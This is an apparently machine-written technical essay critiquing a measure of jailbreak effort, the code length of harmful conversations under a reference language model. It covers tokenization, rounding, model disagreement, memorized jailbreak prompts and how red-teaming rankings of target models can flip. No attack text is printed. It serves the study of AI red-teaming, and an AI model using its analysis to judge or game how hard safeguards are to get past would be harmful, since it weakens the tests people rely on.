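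Researchers can score all reference models in the same unit without retraining them. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues convert a token-based model into one that predicts bytes or words, and add up, at least approximately, the probabilities of all the tokenizations that produce the same text. Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, also convert token-based models to bytes, but leave out token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. The converted models' rankings can still differ because the models learned different things from training.

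Vieira and colleagues (2025) treated nonstandard tokenizations as mistakes because they never occur in the training text. They set the probability of these tokenizations to zero and compared two ways of redistributing it. The global method divides the probability of every standard tokenization by the same number, the chance that the model generates one. For the smallest GPT-2, this took 1.9 bits off every text. Because the correction is the same for every text, it can't change a ranking of complete texts, but for a message in the middle of a conversation it also depends on the history. The local method redistributes probability at each token and is much easier to calculate, but its correction varies from text to text. For the same model, it averaged 0.3 bits on newspaper text and 2.2 bits on Wikipedia.

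### Where a message begins and ends

A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it can't give the first token a probability unless something precedes it. Llama 2 has a special start token for this purpose, and with GPT-2 researchers can use the marker that separates documents in its training text. If researchers don't add one of these, scoring programs commonly skip the prompt's first token. Suppose one attack opens with "How", which would take 5 bits, and another with a rare name that would take 15. Skipping the first token lowers the second attack's count by 10 bits more than the first's. This effect occurs only once per conversation.

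Burden and colleagues mark each change of speaker with a label made up of a line break, the speaker's name and a colon. Their formula counts only the tokens of the user's messages. Counting the labels of those messages too would add bits roughly in proportion to the number of user messages. At 2 bits per label, a conversation with ten user messages would gain 20 bits, and one with a single user message would gain 2.

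Labels change the count even when their own bits are left out, because they are still part of the context. After a name and a colon, a model gives more probability to text that resembles dialogue. Chatbots use a stricter format called a chat template, which puts fixed markers around each message and often general instructions at the top. The input format is unfamiliar to a chatbot scored without its template and to a plain language model scored with one. The format can therefore affect some prompts more than others, but Burden and colleagues report results for only one.

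A single space can change the count. Most tokenizers attach the space between two words to the second word, so " one" and "one" are different tokens. In their 2024 paper, Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", which the proverb continues with "one-eyed man is king". The model gave " one" a probability of 0.98, or 0.03 bits. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, or 21 bits, because the model's training data almost never had a separate space token followed by a word without one.

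A scoring program that puts a space after the colon in each label could make the same mistake with the first word of every message, and the penalty would depend on the word. Line breaks cause a similar problem. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two line breaks as one token at the end of a text, but as two tokens if another word follows. A researcher who tokenizes the history and the new message separately can therefore give the model a token sequence that never occurs in normal text. Tokenizing the whole conversation at once prevents this.

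The count for a repeated word also depends on whether the tokenizer splits it the same way each time. Cao and Rimell measured the model's average loss, which is proportional to code length, on words that recur in Wikipedia articles. The loss was 7.8 for the first occurrence, 3.6 for a repeat with the same tokens and 16.5 for a repeat with different tokens. They created the different splits artificially, by sampling. But with GPT-2's tokenizer, a user can change a word's tokens just by repeating it after an opening quotation mark instead of a space. The increase in loss is probably much smaller in that case, because such variation is common in training text.

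Another choice is whether to count the end of a message. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a text's probability to include the probability that the text stops where it does. Without that factor, the score reflects the total probability of all messages that begin with the same words. Counting the end adds few bits to a complete question and more to a message that breaks off mid-sentence, so the size of this effect also depends on the prompt.

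Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, describe the same problem for single words. Because the space belongs to the next token, the usual probability of a word doesn't account for the word ending there. They correct this by moving the probability of each space to the word before it. In a message's total, these transfers cancel out except at the beginning and end, so they matter more when comparing single words.

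### Long histories and rounding errors

The Roose transcript was too long for Llama 2, so Burden and colleagues kept at most 2,000 tokens of context and removed whole turns when the window was full. This leaves short conversations unchanged. In long ones, the context shrinks abruptly whenever a turn is removed, and losing a 900-token turn cuts it almost in half. The amount of text that fits also depends on the tokenizer. At four bytes per token, 2,000 tokens hold 8,000 bytes, but at three they hold only 6,000.

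Truncation seems more likely to make long conversations look too complex than too simple, although Burden and colleagues suspect the opposite. A model usually predicts a message better when it has more of the history. If the window no longer contains the first mention of a name, for example, the next mention may take as many bits as a new name would. Truncation would then raise the counts of long conversations but not short ones, which could change how they rank.

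Burden and colleagues also found that the software they used reported slightly different values for the probability of "cat" when it was given "The cat sat" and when it was given "The cat sat on the mat". The values should be the same, because a language model predicts "cat" from "The" alone. Burden and colleagues don't give a cause, but rounding is a likely one, because graphics chips often calculate with 16-bit numbers and may add them in a different order when the input gets longer.

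These small differences add up if a researcher calculates a message's code length by subtracting the total for the history alone from the total for the history and message together. If the history has 1,500 tokens and each token's value shifts by 0.01 bits in the same direction between the two runs, the result is off by 15 bits, even if the message is only a few words long. Burden and colleagues report that these errors produced invalid probabilities for long texts.

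They solved this by running the model once on the user's message and the reply together, then adding up the token values for each part separately. They repeated this for each exchange in the conversation. This method requires no subtraction, so errors in the history's own values no longer enter the count. The message's own tokens still have rounding error, which at 0.01 bits each would total at most 0.2 bits for a 20-token message. This error varies between prompts but could only reorder attacks that are practically tied. Quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, can have larger effects because it changes the model's predictions.

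## How far language models disagree about the same text

Two language models give the same prompt different code lengths, even with the same tokenizer and settings. The best measurements of this disagreement come from ordinary text, not jailbreak prompts. They suggest that switching to an unrelated model could easily reverse a difference in code length of a few bits between two short prompts, but would hardly ever reverse a difference of several hundred bits.

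### Scoring 10,000 excerpts with 1,018 models

The largest set of measurements comes from *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025), which scored each of 10,000 text excerpts with 1,018 openly available models, most of them with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The excerpts come from the Pile, a mostly English collection of web pages, scientific papers, program code, court opinions and other text. They are at most 1,024 bytes long and average 972 bytes. Each score is a log-likelihood, which is code length with the sign reversed, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model's 10,000 scores form its log-likelihood vector.

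Oyama and colleagues wanted to know how far apart the models are, and the standard measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from model p to model q is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode text generated by p when the coder uses q's probabilities instead of p's own. Measuring it directly means generating text with every model and scoring it with every other. Oyama and colleagues avoid this with an approximation that needs only the log-likelihood vectors:

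2 × KL(p, q) ≈ variance of [ln p(x) − ln q(x)] across the excerpts x

When the difference d = ln p(x) − ln q(x) is small, the KL divergence is about half the variance of d over texts generated by p. Because q's probabilities add up to 1, the average of e^(−d) over these texts is exactly 1. For small d, e^(−d) is about 1 − d + d²/2, so the average of d must be about half the average of d². The average of d is the KL divergence, and the average of d² is almost the same as the variance. Oyama and colleagues give a more general proof, in which the excerpts can come from any source that both models approximate well.

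For effort rankings, the variance of the difference between two models is more useful than the KL divergence itself, because it measures how much the difference changes from text to text. A constant offset between the models can't change a ranking, and it adds nothing to the variance.

It also includes some disagreement that can't change a ranking. In the invented table, model R ranks attacks A, B and C in the same order as model P, and model S doesn't. Yet the difference from P has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 21 bits for R and only 14 for S. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) describes a similar case, in which two models predict words from their frequency alone, one with flatter probabilities than the other. Their distributions differ, but their scores are almost perfectly correlated.

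The approximation also works for text scored in context, as CC requires. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) extended it to the probability of a response given a prompt. Its rank correlation with KL divergences estimated from generated text was 0.94 for pairs drawn from 8 models and 0.83 for pairs drawn from 24.

### From bits per byte to bits per excerpt

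Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used the same 10,000 excerpts to find out which distances are typical. They report divergence in bits per byte, which has to be converted before it can be compared with the gaps between attacks. For two models picked at random, the median is 2.2 bits per byte, and the conversion goes as follows:

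1. Multiplying 2.2 by the average length of 972.3 bytes gives 2,139 bits per excerpt.
2. Multiplying by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives 1,483 nats.
3. Doubling this gives the variance of the difference, 2,965 square nats.
4. The square root is a standard deviation of 54.5 nats, or 79 bits.

In one line, with k for the divergence in bits per byte and B for the length in bytes:

standard deviation in bits = √(2kB / ln 2) ≈ √(2.9 × k × B)

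The table applies this conversion to the medians from Kishino and colleagues' main comparisons. It also lists the mean divergences.

| Pair of models | Median divergence (bits per byte) | Standard deviation per excerpt | Mean divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model trained with different random seeds | 0.12 | 18 bits | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 33 bits | 1.5 |
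| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 35 bits | 0.80 |
| Different sizes of one model | 0.48 | 37 bits | 0.61 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 | 37 bits | 0.91 |
| Two models of the same family | 0.95 | 52 bits | 2.8 |
| Two models picked at random | 2.2 | 79 bits | 5.3 |

If the differences are normally distributed, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of their average. The average excerpt takes about 690 bits under the model that predicts the excerpts best, so 79 bits is about 11% of a typical code length. Each model scored the excerpts with its own tokenizer, so these figures include the effects of tokenizers.

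The divergence of 2.2 bits per byte is hard to believe if taken literally. It would mean that encoding text generated by one model with the other takes more than 2,000 extra bits per excerpt, about three times the total for an average excerpt. The approximation is meant for models that are close together and may be very inaccurate for models this far apart. This doesn't affect the standard deviations, because Kishino and colleagues calculated their divergences from the variance, and the conversion only reverses their last steps.

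The means are mostly well above the medians because some pairs are much further apart than most. For two random models, the mean of 5.3 bits per byte corresponds to a standard deviation of 122 bits. The distance also depends heavily on the choice of models. In the data of Oyama and colleagues, a re-uploaded copy of Llama 3 8B is practically identical to the original, and a popular fine-tuned version, Hermes 2 Theta, is 0.33 bits per byte away, or 30 bits per excerpt. CodeGemma 2B, a small model for programming, is 2.5 bits per byte from its nearest neighbour, or 83 bits per excerpt. Agreement between two reference models therefore means little unless they are known to be far apart.

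Model size can also matter within one family. The Pythia models share training data but differ in size. Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of 0.28 bits per byte between the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, but 1.7 between the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models, which converts to 69 bits per excerpt. Some of this divergence probably doesn't affect rankings, because a larger model tends to shorten all code lengths, and it can shorten long ones by more bits without changing their order.

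The figure for 8-bit quantization is surprisingly high, since many people treat a quantized model as a smaller copy of the original. But quantization changed the scores of different models in much the same way. Kishino and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions of these changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models, 0.91 among seven Llama 3 models, and 0.67 among models drawn from any family. Quantizing all the reference models should therefore disturb a comparison less than quantizing only one.

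### How often a change of model would reverse a gap

The excerpts are much longer than most jailbreak prompts, so applying these figures to prompts requires some assumptions. Suppose that the difference between two models' code lengths is normally distributed, that its variance is proportional to the text's length, and that it is independent from one prompt to another. Suppose also that neither model needs more bits per byte than the other on average.

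Burden and colleagues scored three example conversations, containing 16, 63 and 278 bytes of user text, with several reference models. For the difference between the scores of two models picked at random, the formula gives standard deviations of 10, 20 and 42 bits. The change in the gap between the 16-byte string and the 63-byte request then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22 bits. If that change is normally distributed, switching models would reverse a 5-bit gap, as under GPT-2, 41% of the time and a 19-bit gap, as under Llama 2, 20% of the time.

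The same calculation for other kinds of pairs gives these chances of a reversal:

| New reference model | 5-bit gap | 19-bit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different random seed | 17% | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuned version | 30% | 2% |
| 8-bit version | 31% | 3% |
| Another model of the same family | 37% | 10% |
| A model picked at random | 41% | 20% |

A 5-bit gap is therefore unreliable even if the new reference model differs only in its random seed. The 278-byte fictional scene, however, takes about 250 bits more than the request under GPT-2. With a randomly chosen new model, the standard deviation for this gap is 47 bits, and the chance of a reversal is below one in 10 million if differences are normally distributed. Real differences have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the exact probability is unreliable, but reversals should still be very rare.

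These results depend heavily on the assumption about length. If the models' differences on successive words are independent, the variance grows in proportion to length. But if one model has seen much more legal text, for example, it would have an advantage on every sentence of a court opinion, and the standard deviation would grow in proportion to length. Scaling down from 972 bytes would then give a standard deviation of only 1 bit for the string and 5 bits for the request. The chance of reversing the 5-bit gap would fall from 41% to 17%, and the chance of reversing the 19-bit gap from 20% to 0.01%.

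The truth is probably between the two assumptions. The gap between string and request would typically change by 22 bits under the first and 5 under the second, and the actual changes among GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama 2 have a root mean square of about 10 bits. The other two gaps in Burden and colleagues' data also changed by amounts between the two predictions. Three texts are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that 41% and 20% are nearer the upper end of the plausible range for prompts like these.

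The same method gives a rough idea of how secure the order of the four target models is. The simplest harmful conversations are short questions. If each is about 40 bytes long, the chance that a random new reference model reverses the order of any two of these conversations depends on the gap as follows:

| Gap between MCCs | Variance proportional to length | Standard deviation proportional to length |
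|---|---|---|
| 4.3 bits (context distillation and RLHF) | 42% | 17% |
| 8.8 bits (plain model and context distillation) | 35% | 3% |
| 16.7 bits (RLHF and rejection sampling) | 23% | 0.01% |

These chances apply to four fixed conversations, but a new reference model can also change which conversation is the simplest for a target. A conversation can have the fewest bits partly because the old reference model happens to assign its wording an unusually high probability, and the new model will then probably assign it more bits.

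The calculation also leaves out any difference in the models' average bits per byte, which can change a ranking if the prompts have different lengths. If a new reference model averages 0.1 bits per byte more than the old one, it adds 6.3 bits to the request and only 1.6 to the string, which would almost cancel a 5-bit gap in which the string is harder. This effect is mostly invisible in the Pile excerpts because nearly all of them have about the same length.

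### Why attacks may differ from the Pile

The Pile mixes different kinds of text, which probably makes models look less consistent than they would be on prompts alone. Of the 10,000 excerpts, 925 are code from GitHub, 1,763 are biomedical papers and 837 are legal documents. Suppose a programming model saves 200 bits on every GitHub excerpt compared with a general model, and the two models agree on everything else. The standard deviation of the difference between the models would be 58 bits across all excerpts, even though both rank the texts within each category in the same order. Two plain English questions belong to the same category, so changing the model should affect the difference between their bit counts much less.

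There is good evidence that the disagreement has this kind of structure. Oyama and colleagues subtracted the averages for each model and each excerpt from their table of 1,018 models and 10,000 excerpts, and found that 42 dimensions account for 90% of the remaining variation. Models that specialise in code formed a compact group. If every model differed from the others at random on every excerpt, 42 dimensions would capture far less. Scores for similar texts therefore tend to rise or fall together when the model changes, so assuming that two prompts are independent is too pessimistic when they are similar, though more reasonable when comparing a cipher with an English sentence.

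But many attacks are unusual texts, and language models disagree more about these. Fehlauer and colleagues studied Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. They used five copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured the KL divergence between the copies' predictions at 4,662 places in the Pile. The copies agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and least on rare tokens, where their predictions differed more after training than before it.

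Disagreement also depended on how predictable the tokens were. The copies agreed closely on tokens that take almost no bits, but they disagreed about as much on tokens that take 1 bit as on those that take 8 or more. A prompt made of rare names, misspellings or code fragments contains few tokens that take almost no bits, so even models that share all their training data could disagree about it by well more per byte than their average for the Pile. Fehlauer and colleagues tested only small models and English text. They found that larger models become more similar to each other late in training, so the effect may be weaker for the 7-billion-parameter models that jailbreak researchers use.

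The Pile results also show that models disagree more about some texts than others. *Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models* (Oyama, Kishino and colleagues, 2025) sampled excerpts at random but favoured those whose scores vary most between models. About 2,200 different excerpts chosen this way gave distances between models as accurate as those from 5,000 excerpts chosen with equal probability. Favouring some excerpts would not help if models disagreed equally about all of them. A single standard deviation for all prompts of a given length is therefore too high for some prompts and too low for others. If a ranking includes a few prompts that models disagree about strongly, most of its reversals will involve those prompts.

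Finally, the published figures leave out some of the disagreement about the texts that language models predict worst. Oyama and colleagues replaced the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods with a fixed limit, so that a few very improbable texts would not dominate the distances. This is sensible for a map of models, but it removes any differences beyond the limit, which was about 2,160 bits per excerpt in the later study. If two models gave an excerpt 2,500 and 4,000 bits, the clipped data would show no difference between them.

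### Rankings that researchers compared directly

Two studies outside jailbreak research compared rankings from several models, which avoids the assumptions about normal distributions and length. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) examines how predictable human- and machine-written texts are, and scores the same texts with GPT-2 medium, OPT 2.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B to test whether its results depend on the reference model. The rank correlations range from 0.88, between GPT-2 and OPT, to 0.94, between Llama and Qwen.

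The paper describes this as strong agreement, which is fair for comparing groups of texts. For individual texts, two models with a rank correlation of 0.88 typically put about 15% of pairs in opposite orders, and two with a correlation of 0.94 about 11%. Most of those pairs will have similar scores. The mixture of human and machine-written text probably raises the correlation, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable, which widens the range of scores. A collection of short harmful questions would have a narrower range, and the same models would probably agree less about their order.

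*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranks 14 programming languages by the median perplexity of code written in them, using 18 models. The results for different models correlate strongly, and related models agree more closely than unrelated ones. Shell, a language for operating system commands, has the highest perplexity under all 18 models, but every other language's rank changes between models. Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, which may explain some of these changes. Taking the median evens out much of the disagreement about individual files, so rankings of single prompts are likely to change more than these rankings of languages.

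### How length hides disagreement

Two reference models' scores for the same set of conversations will probably be highly correlated, but most of that correlation may come from length. Burden and colleagues found a correlation of 0.949 between Llama 2's CC and raw length across 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless conversations in the red-teaming data.

Suppose that a second reference model's CC also has a correlation of 0.949 with length, and that the two models have nothing else in common. If every quantity is rescaled to have a variance of 1, each model's score can be written as

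score = 0.949 × length + remainder

where the two remainders are unrelated to length and to each other. Only the length term contributes to the correlation between the two scores, which is 0.949 × 0.949, or 0.90. Under a normal distribution, these models would put about 86% of all pairs of conversations in the same order. For two conversations of equal length, they would agree only half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

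A partial correlation measures how closely two scores agree once the effect of length has been subtracted from both. If both scores have the same correlation with length, the formula is

partial correlation = (r − 0.949²) / (1 − 0.949²)

where r is the ordinary correlation between the two models' scores.

| Ordinary correlation | Partial correlation, with length removed |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00 |
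| 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

An ordinary correlation of 0.95, which would look excellent in a published paper, would leave a partial correlation of only 0.50 after controlling for length. The seemingly small increase from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise agreement about everything except length from moderate to close.

The problem is worse for the conversations that determine the MCC. Across a whole dataset, code lengths range from a few dozen bits to thousands, and any two reference models will assign more bits to a long conversation than to a one-line question. The conversations with the lowest CC are nearly all short, so their order depends much less on length and mainly on the part of the score that varies between models. Two reference models could therefore have a correlation of 0.98 over the full dataset and still rank different conversations as the easiest.

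## Whose effort the reference model represents

A defender of CC could accept that reference models disagree and reply that this is intended. Burden and colleagues define CC with the user as the reference machine, so it should change from one user to another. A request in Basque is easy for a Basque speaker and hard for almost everyone else, and a measure should not give both people the same number. On this view, two reference models that rank attacks differently are like two people who find different things difficult.

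This defence relies on three premises:

1. Effort differs between people, so any measure of it has to be relative to somebody.
2. A language model's predictions approximate what a typical user would type.
3. The more likely a user is to type a message, the less effort it takes that user.

If all three are true, a language model's code length approximates a typical user's effort.

Effort clearly differs between people. When the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts needed more than seven hours to develop a new attack, it added that a novice would probably need far longer. But this justifies disagreement between reference models only where it corresponds to a difference between people. By the earlier estimate, retraining a model with another random seed would reverse a 5-bit gap between two short prompts about one time in six, and no group of users corresponds to a random seed.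 Burden and colleagues also leave the user out of their notation for MCC because they take the language model to represent "a standard user", so they report one number for each target model rather than one for each kind of user.

### The typical user as a crowd

A language model learns from text by millions of people, and its predictions don't match any one of them. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe an ideal model of human text as a mixture of personas. The probability of a message u in context c is then a weighted average over kinds of speaker z, written here as a sum:

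p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c)

The weight p(z | c) is the probability that a speaker of kind z is the one writing.

A crowd's code length for a message can be far below the average of its members' code lengths. Suppose that one user in 1,000 knows a certain cipher and would need 20 bits for a message in it, while everyone else would need 200. The crowd's probability for the message is almost exactly 0.001 × 2⁻²⁰, because the other 999 users add practically nothing to it. That gives a code length of about 30 bits, made up of the specialist's 20 bits and 10 bits for the rarity of specialists.

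The right value for the risk score that Burden and colleagues propose is 30 bits, because the score depends on how often anyone types the message. But 30 bits underestimates a typical user's effort by 170 bits. Code length is therefore closer to measuring how rare a message is among all writers than how hard it is for an ordinary writer to produce.

### Web text, chatbots and models of users

The crowd also depends on what the model learned from. A base model such as the original Llama 2 learned to predict web pages and other documents, few of which resemble messages to a chatbot. A chat model is trained further to answer such messages, but developers usually don't train it to predict them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of public training data for chatbots, describes a procedure in which the model reads the user's messages as context and is trained to predict only the assistant's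 words. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) calls this the conventional method. This training changes the model's weights without doing anything to keep its predictions of user messages accurate.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did the opposite and trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on the user's side of about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT use. The table gives their perplexities for messages by other WildChat users, converted to bits. For the third column, they gave each model a short summary of what the user wanted.

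| Reference model | Bits per token | Bits per token, given the user's goal | Bits for a 20-token message, goal not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.6 | 5.6 | 132 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 4.7 | 4.4 | 94 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on users | 2.5 | 2.1 | 50 |

If the model with the lowest count is the best model of users, then Llama 2 was a poor choice of standard user, and a model like UserLM-8b would give CC values less than half as large.

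The order of the base and chat versions is less certain, because Kang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared seven base models with their chat versions on five collections of dialogue, including WildChat. The base models predicted human messages about as well as their own output, while the chat versions predicted human messages much worse than their own. The prompt format is the most likely cause of the conflict. Kang and colleagues gave the base models a plain transcript to continue, and told the chat models to simulate the user. In the tests by Naous and colleagues, a base model with 1 billion parameters needed 5.2 bits per token, while the one with 8 billion needed 6.6. A larger model of the same kind should not do so much worse unless something about the input interfered with its predictions.

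*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares six models trained to simulate users, including a successor to UserLM-8b. These are probably better reference models than a chat model instructed to play the user, because research reviewed in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that such chat models write messages that are too predictable and cooperative. But a model trained on WildChat represents people who mostly want help with ordinary tasks, so it may be a poor guide to what an experienced attacker finds easy.

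In the third column of the table, giving the base model the user's goal saves about 1 bit per token, or 21 bits on a message of 20 tokens. CC counts those bits as effort, although people don't have to work to find out what they want. A plain request about an unusual subject therefore has a higher CC than an equally plain request about a common one. The simplest harmful conversations for the four target models are about different subjects, so the gaps between their MCCs may partly reflect how often people write about each subject.

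### Information that an observer can use

Xu and colleagues gave this kind of dependence on an observer a formal basis in 2020, with a theory of usable information. One first chooses a family V of predictors, which stands for everything the observer is able to compute. The uncertainty about Y is the lowest average code length that any predictor in V can achieve for it. The usable information in X about Y is the number of bits by which this falls when the predictors can see X:

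I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

In Shannon's theory, an encrypted letter and its key together contain as much information about the original as a plain copy does. For an observer who can't carry out the decryption, the usable information is close to zero. In 2022, Ethayarajh and colleagues extended the idea of usable information to single examples by comparing the code length of one answer with and without the input.

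The theory supports letting a measure of information depend on the observer, but it requires more than CC provides. The researcher has to specify a family of predictors and then find the member that best predicts the population being studied. Llama 2 is a single predictor that nobody fitted to chatbot users. A researcher who followed the theory might choose "8-billion-parameter models" as the family and "messages that English speakers send to chatbots" as the data, and train accordingly, much as Naous and colleagues did. Differences between random seeds would then count as errors in the estimate rather than as different observers.

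Usable information is still about prediction, however. It can't establish that a message takes little effort because it is predictable.

### What reading times show

The best evidence that code length is related to human effort comes from studies of reading. Psycholinguists call a word's code length its surprisal, and people spend more time reading words with higher surprisal. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites findings from eleven languages and an analysis of more than 2.2 million English measurements in which the extra time was proportional to the number of bits.

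In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found that language models that predict text better predict human reading times worse. They tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and from the eye movements of 10 people who read newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted the times from simple features such as word length, then added each model's surprisal and measured how much the fit improved. In every family, the smallest model improved the fit most, and the improvement shrank with each larger model.

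The larger models' surprisal underestimated how long people took to read mainly on nouns, adjectives and names. A large model has been trained on enough specialist text to predict an obscure name that most readers wouldn't expect. Many harmful requests contain technical terms, so switching to a larger reference model would probably lower the counts for these requests more than for requests in everyday words, even though the technical requests are no easier for an ordinary person to write.

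The amount of training matters as well as the model's size. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that surprisal from most models predicted human reading times best after about two billion training tokens. Llama 2 was trained on about a thousand times as many.

The larger models might fit reading times worse because they memorized the test passages, many of which are available online. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two large training collections and found few long overlaps with the passages. They then trained three models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage, and the larger models still fit reading times worse.

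Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) offer a more serious reply in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers normally take its predictions from the last one. Kuribayashi and colleagues also took predictions from the intermediate layers of 21 models, and found that some of these layers in large models fit the human data as well as small models do, or better. The best layer depended on what people were doing. The table shows how much surprisal improved the fit (higher is better).

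| Human measure | Layers 20–40% of the way through | Last fifth of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements, newspaper editorials | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| Reading word by word, stories | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| Choosing the next word from two options, stories | 4.3 | 31.8 |

Code length uses the last layer, which matches quick reading poorly but is the best match for the slower task of choosing a word. Writing involves choosing words, so the last row gives some support for using ordinary code length to measure a writer's effort.

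In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) explain the results for quick reading with much simpler statistics. They compared 470 people's reading times with how common each word is and how often it follows the preceding one to four words. Reading times correlated most strongly with a word's overall frequency and its frequency after the one preceding word. Language models fit reading times best at the stage of training when their predictions most resemble these frequencies.

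Work on adjusting models to human data also implies that a researcher who wants a stand-in for people can't simply choose the model with the shortest code lengths. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) trained models to predict reading times and found that they became worse at predicting the next word. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that chat models fit reading behaviour worse than base models with the same perplexity. These findings also weaken the case for UserLM-8b, because its low counts show that it predicts users well, but not that it assigns longer codes to the messages users find difficult.

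The effort of reading a prompt differs from the effort of writing it, because a reader only has to recognise words that somebody else has chosen. An attacker may spend days thinking of a plain sentence that takes five seconds to read, or can paste unreadable gibberish with no effort.

### Inventing, copying and typing an attack

A user's effort can include at least three kinds of work. The user may invent an attack by finding a wording that gets past the target model, usually after many failures, or may find an existing attack online and paste it. The third kind is typing, for which raw length is a good enough measure.

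Copying an attack can take much less time than inventing one. The UK AI Security Institute's two times were 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness and more than seven hours with a new attack. If somebody published the new attack, the next person might also need only minutes, but the attack's wording, and therefore its code length under any fixed reference model, would not change.

A prompt's code length could fall when the reference model is newer. For example, a jailbreak prompt of 1,200 characters might spread through internet forums. A reference model trained before the prompt appeared might need 1 bit per character, or 1,200 bits. A model trained afterwards on thousands of copies might need 50 bits for the opening words, which are enough to identify the prompt, and 10 bits for the rest. The total of 60 bits is a reasonable measure of the effort of copying the prompt, since someone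 looking for it would need to know about as much as those opening words. But it understates the effort of inventing the prompt, which doesn't shrink when other people copy it, and the effort of typing out all 1,200 characters by hand.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorization in just these terms, as the bits that a trained model saves on a text compared with a baseline model:

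memorized bits = L_baseline(x) − min[L_baseline(x), L_model(x)]

Measured against the earlier model, the later one has memorized 1,200 − 60 = 1,140 bits of the prompt. Some of that saving could come from knowing English better, so the ideal baseline would be an equally capable model that had never seen the prompt.

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that they can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that also holds for a model the size of Llama 2 7B, its capacity is about 25 billion bits, enough for some 20 million prompts like this one. But Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so that is only about a hundredth of a bit per token. If a prompt appears once in the training data, training will probably shorten its encoding very little, but it may shorten the encoding of a famous prompt a great deal.

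The discount also depends on the model. Oh and colleagues trained their three models further on the reading passages, repeating the same passages at every step. After the same number of steps, predictions had improved more in the larger models. Two reference models trained on the same copies of a jailbreak prompt could therefore give it very different counts.

Even without memorization, a model's training date affects its code lengths. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared Llama 2 with its predecessor, LLaMA, on texts from different months. The two compressed texts from October 2017 to January 2020 about equally well. LLaMA did markedly worse on texts written after its training data ended, while Llama 2's performance stayed about the same until its own data ended in September 2022. ChatGPT came out two months later, so its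 name in a prompt is an unfamiliar word to Llama 2, even though everyone who types it knows it.

As a result, the measured effort of jailbreaking a target model can fall over the years even if the target doesn't change. Suppose the easiest known attack on one target is a famous prompt and the easiest on another is an unpublished one. A newer reference model that saw the famous prompt in training lowers the measured effort for the first target only, and can change which target appears harder to jailbreak. The red-teaming conversations that Burden and colleagues scored are public, so newer models may have seen them in training too.

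Researchers can avoid memorization by using a reference model older than every attack in the comparison, but such a model lacks knowledge that today's users have. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a test of how well 80 language models compress text, instead uses newly collected text, most recently from July 2026. Jailbreak researchers could do the same by scoring only attacks too recent for any of the reference models to have seen.

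Repetition within a conversation has a similar effect. When *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) gave language models a text they had already processed, surprisal dropped to almost zero and no longer predicted how long people took to reread it. CC therefore assigns almost no effort to the second copy of a long prompt, which is accurate if the user pasted it but too low if they retyped it.

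### Counting pairs of tokens instead

Boreiko and colleagues avoid many of these problems with their bigram model, which is a table of counts and not a neural network. Its trillion tokens come from encyclopedia articles, books, scientific papers, program code, Reddit posts and web pages. The probability of token w after token v is

p(w | v) = count(v, w) / count(v)

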